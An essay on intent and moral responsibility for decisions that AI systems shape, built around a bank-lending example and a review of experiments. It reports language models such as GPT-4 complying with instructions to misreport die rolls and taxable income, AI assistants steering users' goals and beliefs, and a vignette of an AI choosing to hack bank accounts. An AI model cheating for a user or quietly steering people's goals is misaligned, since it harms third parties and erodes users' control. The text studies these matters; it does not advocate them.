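Suppose a loan earns the bank 10 units if the borrower repays and costs it 50 if not, and a careful officer puts the chance of default at 40 per cent. Refusing is worth 0 to her, and approving is worth:

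0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14

If approving were guaranteed to avoid the loss from a default, it would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is better than refusing, so she intends to avoid that loss. If approving were guaranteed to also leave the protected group with fewer loans, it would still be worth −14, so she doesn't intend to reduce the group's loans.

Strictly applied, the definition has the less expected implication that she intends to refuse only the people who would default, because approving would be as good as refusing if no money were guaranteed to go out in those cases. If this applicant would have repaid, she didn't intend to refuse him in those circumstances, although she signed the form deliberately. Ward and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a robotic surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation that was the only chance of saving him.

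That seems to describe her aim correctly, but the definition covers only direct intent, so it is a poor way to clear anyone of blame. Under it, an officer who knows that the model turns away qualified members of one group has the same intent as an officer who doesn't know.

### What the officer and the AI are trying to do

The officer who signs everything has a different purpose from the careful one. She intends to clear her queue, and she would have signed an approval just as readily. Her alternative is to open the file, which takes time and may leave her having to defend an override. If opening the file were guaranteed to be as quick as signing and to cause no trouble, it would suit her just as well. A guarantee that the applicant would still be refused would not make it more attractive to her. The managers want fewer defaults, so the refusal serves their purpose rather than hers.

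An AI's beliefs and preferences are harder to establish. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They tried it on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is some evidence that GPT-4 gave its first answer to get the user to seek help.

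The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra words may have alerted the model to what it was translating, or changed how it balanced helpfulness against harmlessness. They prove that the behavioural test agrees with their original definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches to a different action only when it gains by doing so. They think GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful, though the C-4 case suggests treating that assumption with some care.

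The bank's credit-scoring model has no intent under the behavioural test, because its settings are fixed and it doesn't adapt to the results of its recommendations. It comes little closer to meeting the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, which requires an agent to want an outcome, believe an act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers systems that learn from rewards without any model of the results of their actions. They could plausibly be said to want what they are rewarded for, but saying they have beliefs may go too far.

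An AI agent that plans its own way to a goal is a better candidate for having intent. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring such systems from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, self-started action, persistence and coherence, then averaging the results. Nobody has validated the score yet. More usefully, they argue that developers decide how much memory, planning and tool access a system gets, and so largely decide how purposeful its behaviour will be.

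### A vague goal and a harmful means

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to cut loan defaults by a tenth, and it does so by marking down applicants from colleges whose former students often default. The agent intends to cut defaults and to mark down those applicants as a means of doing so. The manager certainly intends to cut defaults, but whether she intends the means depends on what she expected the agent to do, and a vague instruction lets her avoid thinking about that.

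Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people use this freedom. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so a reported six paid six cents whatever the die had shown. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a simple program, and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

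| Who reported, and how | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| The program, following a rule the participant wrote for each roll | about 75% |
| The program, trained on example data the participant chose | about 50% |
| The program, pursuing a goal the participant set on a dial | about 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate. Those who delegated behaved in much the same way.

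To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a one as a six. With the dial, a participant only chose a setting between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The real rolls added up to 35, and the program changed individual numbers to reach a total set by the dial, up to 60. A participant could therefore collect an extra 25 cents without naming a false number. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating morally easier, because people can profit from the lie without seeing themselves as having told it.

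The 15 per cent figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, only one of which counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. But random choice can't explain the whole result, because between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported rolls instead.

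A participant who turns the dial to profit and understands the game intends the false reports, because the rolls are fixed and misreporting them is the only way to earn more. The manager has a better excuse, because there are honest ways to cut defaults and she may have assumed that the agent would find one. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing algorithm, marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that engaged in unlawful price-fixing. A landlord who bought it could have wanted higher rents without intending collusion.

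Ignorance is a weaker excuse if the manager suspects the truth and avoids asking. Ashton notes that courts sometimes treat such wilful blindness as knowledge. He also suggests that owners would find it harder to plead ignorance if there were a clear way to establish what their algorithms intend. A manager who could have asked the agent for its plan but chose not to is closer to being reckless than to being innocently surprised.

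A dishonest order also needs someone to carry it out. In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. For the die rolls, people asked no more of it from machines than from humans. In a second task they reported earnings subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross, and here they asked machines for slightly more cheating. The bigger difference was in how often the recipients obeyed when told to cheat as much as possible:

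| Task | Humans who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Reporting taxable income | 26% | 61% |

The human recipients gave up a bonus when they refused. Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also mostly complied. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may well behave differently. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's message, worked better than general reminders about honesty.

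When a manager gives a human team a vague target, someone may object to the obvious way of meeting it. If the manager gives the target to an AI that doesn't object, and nobody else sees the method it chose, no one may ever have to decide whether that method is acceptable.

### A goal the AI proposed

People can also take their goals from the AI. Kim and colleagues studied chat logs and found that AI supplies more of a goal as the goal gets more specific. They designed their method to detect influence that isn't visible in the final product. It breaks a conversation into small actions and each goal into requirements that someone could check separately, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. A language model then identifies who stated each requirement and which earlier messages prompted it. In manual checks, the method was over 90 per cent accurate.

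Tracing the prompts matters because a user may state a requirement that the AI led them to. In a sample of 30 user-stated requirements, the AI most often influenced users through a draft or other work that made them think of something to add or change. A manager who reads an AI's draft lending policy and asks for a stricter rule on job history has stated the rule herself, but might never have thought of it without the draft.

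An AI creates a much larger share of a task's requirements when its instructions are vague. Kim and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model played the user and another the assistant. The assistant normally created 31 per cent of the requirements, but 70 per cent when the simulated user gave only loose directions. Assistants that had to send a message before each action contributed 43 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for those that could act without one. Some choices may have gone into the work without being stated, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that those assistants followed the user more closely.

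Kim and colleagues also showed ten people an analysis of their own travel-planning sessions with an AI. Nine said they noticed things they had missed. One was surprised at how much the AI had been "making decisions without me explicitly stating them". Another agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

After seeing the analysis, participants lowered their ratings of their own contribution to *carrying out* the task by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Their average ratings of who had shaped the goals changed less, rising 0.2 for themselves and falling 0.4 for the AI. Individual ratings of the AI's role in shaping the goals still changed by 1.6 points on average, some up and some down. This suggests that participants were unsure who had set the goals but did not consistently overrate themselves. The sample was tiny, and the scores on the screen may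 have influenced their ratings.

If the manager at the bank reads a proposed rule and adopts it because she expects it to reduce defaults, she intends to apply it, no matter who thought of it. If the AI put the rule in paragraph nine and she approved the document without noticing the rule, she intends to adopt a lending policy but has no intention about that rule.

### Whether agreeing afterwards is enough

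If she finds paragraph nine a month later and decides she likes it, there is a good case for calling the purpose hers from then on. People get most of their goals from parents, colleagues and employers, and we still consider those goals their own. Ye applies the same standard to academic peer review, where a reviewer may use an AI-written criticism if they have independently assessed it, agree with it and can defend it. Ward and colleagues' definition also depends only on what makes an action worth choosing, not on where the goal came from.

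One objection is that the influence that supplied the goal may also have led the person to agree to it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who sent messages the AI had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", so their approval at the time was a poor guide to what they would stand by.

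People can also agree sincerely but without much commitment. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, had 470 people reflect on their past year. Some then wrote three personal goals, while others received goals that a language model had drawn from their reflections. The AI's goals were more specific and better structured, but felt less like people's own. Two weeks later, 72.8 per cent of those who had written their goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6 per cent of those who had received them. Both groups' goals were based on their own reflections, so the difference seems to come from who wrote the goals.

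People tend to drop a resolution to exercise that they only half regard as their own, which limits the harm. But a lending rule takes effect the day the manager signs it and continues to apply however little she cares about it, so her lack of commitment does not protect the applicants.

A person can make a purpose her own by agreeing to it later, if she knows what she is agreeing to and would drop it given good reason. Ye's reviewer meets that standard. The traveller who liked the plan but hadn't noticed the choices in it does not, at least for those choices. Later agreement also doesn't change what a person intended earlier. An officer who signs a refusal unread, then opens the file and finds that she agrees, did not intend to turn away a bad risk when she signed. She now intends to let the refusal stand, which is a new decision and her first about that applicant.

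### Innocent parts and a discriminatory whole

In the hardest case, no one has a bad purpose. Suppose the bank's model wrongly recommends refusing 20 of every 100 qualified applicants in each of two groups, A and B. The officer's own rule of thumb is to overrule the model for long-standing customers, because she knows their history. Half of the qualified applicants in each group are long-standing customers, so her rule looks fair too. But the model's mistakes fall mostly on long-standing customers in group A and mostly on newcomers in group B, so her rule corrects more of them in group A.

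| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Long-standing customers among them | 50 | 50 |
| Wrongly marked for refusal by the model | 20 | 20 |
| Approved by the officer after all | 16 | 4 |
| Refused in the end | 4 | 16 |

Qualified people in group B are four times as likely to be refused, but this gap appears only when someone counts the final decisions. An audit of the model alone would show equal error rates, and a check of the officer's rule would show that it covers equal shares of both groups.

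Nobody intends this gap. If another arrangement were certain to produce it, that certainty wouldn't make the arrangement more attractive to the vendor, the officer or the managers. Their purposes also don't combine into a discriminatory one, because the vendor wants accurate scores and the officer wants to be fair to customers she knows. Chiappetta and Mahari describe a similar failure with AI agents, in which the developers lack the required state of mind, the users are too far from the decisions, and the system can't bear legal duties.

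The parties may come to foresee more, though, even if their purposes don't change. The officer can't see the pattern from single files, but the managers can ask for the final refusals by group. If they keep both the model and the officer's rule after seeing the figures, they knowingly accept the gap, much as Bob accepted the loss of Alice's car. If they suspect a gap and decide not to ask, they are like the manager who preferred not to see the agent's plan.

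## Moral responsibility when control and knowledge are split

Philosophers traditionally require both knowledge and control for moral responsibility. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (2025) explains these conditions for doctors who use AI. Control concerns a person's power to influence an outcome, and knowledge concerns what that person should know or could reasonably be expected to know. Managers who decide not to ask for refusals broken down by group could have found out about the gap and stopped it.

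Others involved in the bank's decisions meet one condition much better than the other. The officer can stop any single refusal, but she can't see how the model produced its result or how the refusals add up. The vendor's developers know what went into the model, but they can't stop a refusal. If one person must have both control and knowledge, dividing a decision among enough people and machines might leave nobody morally responsible for it.

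### Matthias's argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines make this happen more and more often. One of his examples is a lift that studies the traffic in an office tower and adjusts its own program. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. The argument runs roughly as follows:

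1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible when it works as specified, and the maker is responsible when it doesn't.
3. Nobody can predict everything that a learning machine will do.
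4. In a growing number of situations, no human expert can supervise the machine, because it has more information than the expert, because it works too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. Society can't do without these machines, since simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. Therefore, there is a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

The loan case is a hard test for this argument because a person who was present could have intervened. Premise 1, which requires control and knowledge, does not excuse the managers if knowledge includes what they ought to have found out.

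The division between maker and operator (premise 2) works well for a candle, another of Matthias's examples. If someone burns their house down with an ordinary candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Similarly, the vendor can argue that the bank has to answer for the refusals because the model predicted defaults as accurately as promised. But whoever lights a candle usually also decided to have one in the house, whereas at the bank the managers put the model into service and the officer works with it. The bank's "operator" is therefore two parties with different powers.

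Whether anyone could have predicted the harm (premise 3) depends on which harm we mean. Matthias points out that developers can test a neural network on examples but can't read what it has learned, and that good test results don't guarantee that its next answer will be right. So the vendor could not have known that the model would misjudge a particular applicant. But the harm that the audit found was a statistical pattern in refusals by group. The model's settings are fixed, unlike the lift's, so anyone who had run old files through it and counted the refusals by group could have found that pattern before the bank refused a single person.

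Matthias rejected the idea of having a human expert check each output (premise 4), because if an expert were always available, "nobody would need the machine in the first place." Banks and hospitals now routinely pay for both the expert and the machine. But his point about information still applies to the officer, because she can't compare an applicant with thousands of past borrowers as the model does. She can intervene, but she can't always tell when she should.

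The claim that society can't do without such machines (premise 5) is the least convincing here. The bank could have avoided the harm without giving up credit scoring, perhaps by removing just one variable.

So the argument may establish a responsibility gap for a single wrongful refusal that nobody could have foreseen, but not for the pattern of refusals, which the managers could have discovered and stopped. Matthias accepts that such gaps sometimes occur with ordinary technology too. If radio signals take 20 minutes to reach a remotely controlled Mars vehicle and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He worries that such cases will become common and will include harms people are unwilling to treat as accidents.

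### Too few responsible people, or too many

A common reply is that whoever chose to use an unpredictable machine is responsible for that choice. The usual answer, which Vallor and Vierkant (2024) give in *Find the Gap*, is that refusing to use such machines would be a mistake if they do more good than harm overall. That may justify the bank in using a model that makes fewer errors than its officers, but not in using one without checking who bears the errors.

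The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. As Vallor and Vierkant describe his view, we already have ways of holding people accountable for the unpredictable behaviour of agents that can't be responsible themselves, such as dogs that bite. We also demand reasons from people whose unconscious biases prevent them from giving the true ones. Responsibility takes many forms, including demanding an explanation and insisting that someone do better next time, and at least one of these will usually fit. Vallor and Vierkant agree with much of this, but object that Tigard does not clearly explain what justifies these practices. They need a justification because the bank can always find someone to discipline, whether or not that is fair.

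Kiener holds in *AI and Responsibility* (2025) that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. His main example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to ask what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. This answerability differs from strict liability because a driver who took proper care can still escape blame.

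Kiener thinks that with AI this produces an abundance of responsible people. The developers, the managers, the compliance unit and the officer all contributed to the refusals, and each had some duty to guard against unfair ones. An applicant could reasonably demand an answer from any of them.

The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. Even if Kiener is right that he is, the argument fills only part of Matthias's gap. Matthias counts people as responsible if they should be able to explain themselves when asked, or if they are fit targets for attitudes such as resentment and praise. Kiener's argument covers only explanation, because if all four parties took due care, all four must answer but none is to blame. An applicant may also find that each of the four refers her to the next.

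### Someone who can feel the applicant's anger

Vallor and Vierkant think the dispute over control and knowledge misses the main problem. People often lack both even when no machine is involved, because they act on influences they don't notice and invent reasons afterwards. Holding them responsible still makes sense if it helps them become more responsible. It does this largely through emotion, because other people's anger or disappointment hurts, and the person hurt by it learns to take more care.

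An AI can't feel answerable to the people it harms, and the people behind it are often too far away to feel that either. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap, and attribute it more to the number of people involved than to the machine's opacity. A clinician who misses a diagnosis and can't explain why still has to face her patient, and may be more careful next time. If an AI sends the patient the same wrong diagnosis, and a team of doctors and engineers only samples its results, nobody on the team has met the patient and it is unclear who owes the patient an answer. But a single doctor who had invented, built and run the system alone would plainly have to answer for the error, even without understanding it any better than the team does. Vallor and Vierkant note that large companies had the same gap long before AI.

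Their other example is an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. The agent did not cause the delay and can't fix it, so the passenger's anger hurts the agent without improving anything. The loan officer is somewhere between the clinician and the desk agent. An applicant's distress might lead her to read the next file more carefully, but it can't change the lending criteria, because the managers who set them never meet the applicant. The bank could have those managers hear complaints directly, but it would need to test whether this helps, since facing angry people can make someone more careful or just more defensive.

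### What makes human control meaningful

If control and knowledge are split because of how organisations arrange the work, those organisations could arrange it differently. Campaigners and diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have demanded *meaningful human control*, without agreeing on what it is. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two necessary conditions for it, adapted from a theory of free will.

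The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond reliably to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if those reasons or facts were different. One program seemed very good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A credit model that uses the default rate at an applicant's college may have a similar fault, because it would mark her down for her former classmates' defaults however reliable she was.

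The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets both requirements. The same would be true at the bank if only the vendor knew that the model was unreliable for some applicants and only the officer expected to be held responsible for the refusals.

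The person who satisfies the condition doesn't have to be the officer or anyone else present when the bank makes a decision. A manager who understood the model and accepted responsibility for its effects would satisfy it. Merely clicking "approve" wouldn't qualify an officer, because being in a position to intervene isn't enough.

These conditions don't guarantee a good decision. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to gain an advantage has meaningful human control over it, and is to blame because of that control. The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons count. The bank wants to avoid losses, the law requires fair treatment, and an applicant wants the bank to consider her history. A model that responds perfectly to the bank's reasons could still fail to respond to the law's or the applicant's.

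### Power to override, but no judgement

Suppose the bank gives its officers real power to override the model, and a manager understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, argues that something may still be missing. He imagines a recruiter who reviews a ranking of job candidates, produced by a system that has learned from the firm's past hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". She can always override the ranking, but no one at the firm, including her, has decided what makes a high performer, or whether that is the right thing to look for in this job.

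Walton calls the missing element authorship. Someone has to judge what the system is for and what standard its outputs must meet, and answer for those judgements. They can be made early, but for each case someone must also check the output, decide to act on it, and stand behind the result. Control concerns how the system operates, and a person can have plenty of it while using criteria nobody has examined.

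Lending shows how much these criteria can settle. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), points out that a bank may design its system to rule out risky borrowers even if that excludes some safe ones. Suppose again that a loan earns the bank 10 units if the borrower repays and costs it 50 if not. If p is the chance of default, the bank expects to gain from approving only when:

10(1 − p) − 50p > 0

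The cutoff is one in six, or about 17 per cent, so the bank refuses everyone with a 20 per cent chance of default, although four in five of them would repay. If the bank also counted each wrongful refusal as a loss of 10 units, because of the harm to the applicant, the cutoff would rise to about 29 per cent and it would approve these people. The officer cannot learn from any file which cutoff is right. She may judge every applicant's risk perfectly and still never consider whether the bank should count a wrongful refusal as a loss.

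A defender of meaningful human control could reply that the tracking condition already covers this, since a model that ignores harm to applicants isn't responding to the relevant moral reasons. Walton answers that someone still has to judge which reasons are relevant. To show that this judgment is a separate requirement, he describes a system that sorts customer support requests by how likely they are to escalate. Everyone accepts the criterion, but the operator has never decided how good a prediction must be before she acts on it. It is hard to see what has gone wrong in this case, which suggests that authorship matters mainly where people could reasonably dispute the criteria, as in lending and hiring.

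A more serious objection is that professionals routinely apply criteria they did not write, as judges do with statutes and doctors do with guidelines. Walton replies that a person can adopt criteria as well as invent them. The medical profession has examined its standards and can revise them. A doctor commits herself to those standards when she joins the profession, whereas the firm only bought a tool that happened to contain a definition of merit.

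This is a good reply, but it shifts the blame from the officer to the bank. If the bank's credit committee had examined and adopted the model's criteria, the officer could have done exactly the same work with no authorship missing. The problem with her signature must therefore lie in what her employer failed to do. Walton largely accepts this and says the failure is primarily institutional.

It can also be reasonable to rely on a source that has proved itself. Nobody expects a loan officer to recalculate a score that has been right for years. Walton agrees that such trust can be rational, but worries that because it is rational, people stop seeing a need to check. He compares this to the space shuttle Challenger, where each safe return made a part operating outside its tested limits seem more acceptable.

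The officer may reasonably trust the model on questions its record has tested. A long record of accurate predictions is a good reason to believe the model when it puts the chance of default at 20 per cent, but not a reason to think that 20 per cent is too high, because repayment data cannot test that judgement.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over what went wrong, while the rest of the system escapes it. In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish called this a *moral crumple zone*, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

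Walton extends the idea to people with plenty of control, such as the recruiter in his imagined case. He argues that blame tends to fall on whoever is closest to the final act and easiest to replace. If the firm dismisses her, it appears to have dealt with the problem, but the next recruiter gets the same ranking based on the same criteria. Because the case is imagined, it is better as a warning about incentives than as evidence of how often firms behave this way. Experiments are needed to show how people actually divide blame between a person and an AI.

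The bank could reply that the officer knew the job involved signing refusals. Accepting a role can create responsibilities. A ship's captain answers for much that the crew does, and few people find that unfair, because the captain also commands the crew. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, the pilot should check that the system will allow him to do what he ought to do in an emergency. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check, and if they did their work badly, the responsibility may be theirs. The designers must also make it reasonably easy for him to check.

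By the same reasoning, the bank can fairly hold the officer to her role if she knew what she would be answerable for and had the time, information and authority to do the job. She must also have been able to override the model, or report a problem with it, without being penalized. If she accepted the job because she needed the salary, and then found that every override counted against her, her acceptance gives the bank little basis for holding her responsible.

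Even a fair role can justify only some demands on the officer. The bank can expect her to explain a refusal to the applicant and can blame her for a mistake she would have caught by reading the file, but not for a pattern that no file could have shown her. Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, would call on a particular person to fill a gap only if there are reasons to call on that person and no other way to achieve the same good. An apology and a change of criteria from the managers would do more for the applicants than the officer's dismissal, so the bank could not defend dismissing her as a way to fill the gap.

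### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it hits someone, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing. If people lacked control or knowledge when the bank refused an applicant, tracing suggests asking whether they had both earlier.

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) applies tracing to the decision to delegate a task to a machine. Porter attributes the resulting harm to the people who delegated the task on the ground and to those who designed and approved the system for that task, even if none of them foresaw the harm. They are also to blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk they imposed on others.

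The managers fit this description well, because they chose to delegate the assessment of applicants to a model. The officer didn't choose the model, but if she signs refusals without reading them, she has delegated her own part of the work to it. That is not the managers' doing unless they gave her too little time to read.

To support blame, the earlier choice must have been one whose risks the person could have recognised. The drunk driver knows that drinking makes an accident more likely. At the bank, the relevant choices differ in this respect:

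| Earlier choice | What the person could have foreseen |
|---|---|
| The developers include the college default rate | That the model would mark down reliable people from some colleges |
| The managers adopt the model without asking for results by group | That it might refuse one group more often, and that they wouldn't notice |
| The officer starts signing refusals unread | That she would miss mistakes visible in a file |

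Tracing therefore assigns responsibility for different harms to different people. The officer's choice makes her responsible for the wrongful refusals she would have stopped by reading, but not for the pattern. Responsibility for the pattern traces back to the managers and the developers.

Relying on an opaque model is not necessarily a fault. Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act by which someone culpably worsens their own knowledge, such as a doctor's failure to keep up with new research. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) applies the idea to a radiologist who defers to an AI that can't explain its diagnoses. The radiologist then knows less about the basis for a diagnosis, but refusing to use the AI would keep the errors and biases of unaided doctors. Since either choice leaves the radiologist ignorant of something, ignorance alone can't show that the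 choice was wrong. How the hospital dealt with the ignorance it accepted matters more, for example whether it tested the AI on cases with known outcomes.

Tracing also works less well when there was no clear moment of choice. The officer may have read every file in her first month, skimmed them in her sixth, and stopped opening them in her second year, because the model kept being right. Each step was small, and she may not have noticed most of them. Her fault is then closer to negligence than to the drunk driver's recklessness. Her managers were better placed to notice, since they could have seen from the bank's records how many refusals she signed in an hour.

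## How people assign blame between a person and an AI

Even if the managers were better placed to notice the problem, the bank may still dismiss the officer, and a jury may find against her. Juries, employers and users act on ordinary judgements about blame, so it matters how people make them. But these judgements don't settle who is responsible, because most people could wrongly blame the officer for a pattern she could not have seen.

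Psychologists usually study blame with vignettes, which are short invented stories about an error. Participants say who was to blame and face no consequences for their answers.

### Paired with a colleague or with an AI

Nyilasy and colleagues ran four vignette studies with 1,801 participants in total. In each story, a team of two at a lender made an error while processing loan applications, with no indication of which teammate had caused it. Some participants read about a person working with a human colleague, and others about a person working with an AI. They then divided responsibility between that person and the colleague or the AI on a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the person. In some versions, participants imagined being that person.

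| Study and error | Person judged | Share with a colleague | Share with an AI | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| 2. Falsified financial information | Another | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
| 2. Wrong file numbers | Another | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| 3. Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
| 4. Discrimination | Another | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
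| 4. Discrimination | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

The person's share was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI. The largest gap is listed as 14 points in one of the paper's tables, but it is 13 when calculated from the averages in the text. The effect size d is the gap divided by the typical spread of the answers, with 0.2 conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. Whether the error was serious or just a nuisance made no significant difference. In the fourth study, people gave themselves about 9 points less than they gave an employee called Jo, but working with an AI raised both shares by a similar amount.

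This is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame, and here they could have put it on a machine. But participants in the first study still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility. Participants also disagreed much more about AI teammates. In the second study's story about falsified information, most answers stayed near the middle when both employees were human, but they spread about twice as widely when one was an AI. Some of the effect may therefore come from a habit of splitting blame evenly between colleagues, which people drop when one of them is an AI.

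Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to people thinking that an AI has less freedom than a colleague to act on its own judgement. In the second study, this perceived difference in autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point gap. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen a rating that fitted the answer they had just given. The evidence for two other explanations was weaker. Working with an AI did not significantly increase the threat people felt to their self-worth. People also saw less of a mind in the AI than in a colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

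The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they didn't publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. The first study's result alone would be weak evidence, but the effect appeared in all six comparisons. These all concerned lending, so the effect may not extend to medicine or driving.

### Who gave the order and who carried it out

Varying how much freedom the AI has is a better test of the autonomy explanation. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) does this with a story in which an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. In one version, Brown tells the AI to hack the bank. In another, he only asks it to "generate money quickly", and it chooses hacking by itself. Other versions swap the roles, so that the AI gives the instruction and Brown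 does the hacking. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

When the instruction was vague, people put more blame on whoever carried out the hack, human or AI. When the instruction specified the crime, they blamed the human more, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out. They assigned 87 points of blame to a human who followed an order to hack but only 47 to an AI that did the same, presumably because they think a human could have refused. Ratings of how much each party caused the losses followed the same pattern.

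More freedom did not always mean more blame, however. In another version, the AI also set the goal, after deciding that money would increase its influence, and people blamed it no more than when it had chosen only the means. An earlier study, *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), found that participants held a supervisor more responsible for an AI that worked under supervision than for one that was completely autonomous.

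The loan officer's position is closest to the third row, because the AI proposes a specific refusal and she carries it out. If people judged her the same way, she would get most of the blame. But they would probably judge her less harshly, because a single refusal looks like ordinary business, while hacking a bank is obviously wrong.

Carro and Lagnado also added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer knew from its own tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway. People gave Brown 88 points of blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. In the version where Brown only asked for money, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and people considered it about as much a cause of the losses as the AI. Ratings of Brown were significantly lower than in the story without a developer, even though the new story added that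 he had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The AI's ratings hardly changed.

Similarly, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28 when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that executed it. His actions were the same in both versions. The scale did not force the drop, because participants could have given everyone 100. How much people blame the loan officer may therefore depend on who else appears in the account they read. They might blame her more after reading an audit report that described only her and the model than after reading one that also described the vendor and the managers.

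### A tool that gets some of the credit

People can hold an AI responsible even when all it does is warn a driver. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver who reaches a junction in bad visibility while another car approaches with right of way. If the car's AI assistant was switched on, it warned the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated their agreement with statements about responsibility from −100 to 100.

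| Outcome | Change in the driver's rating with the AI on | Change in the AI's rating with it on |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 28 points lower | 47 points higher |
| Crash avoided | 43 points lower | 137 points higher |

Participants mostly described the AI assistant as a tool, yet they gave it part of the responsibility. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. They held the active AI much more responsible for avoiding a crash than for failing to prevent one, but rated the driver's responsibility about the same in both cases.

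In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues removed the AI label and described a crash involving an ordinary warning system. Participants did not rate that system as more responsible when it was switched on. Since it did much the same job as the AI, the word "AI" seems to have been enough to make people divide responsibility between the person and the system. The researchers preregistered both studies.

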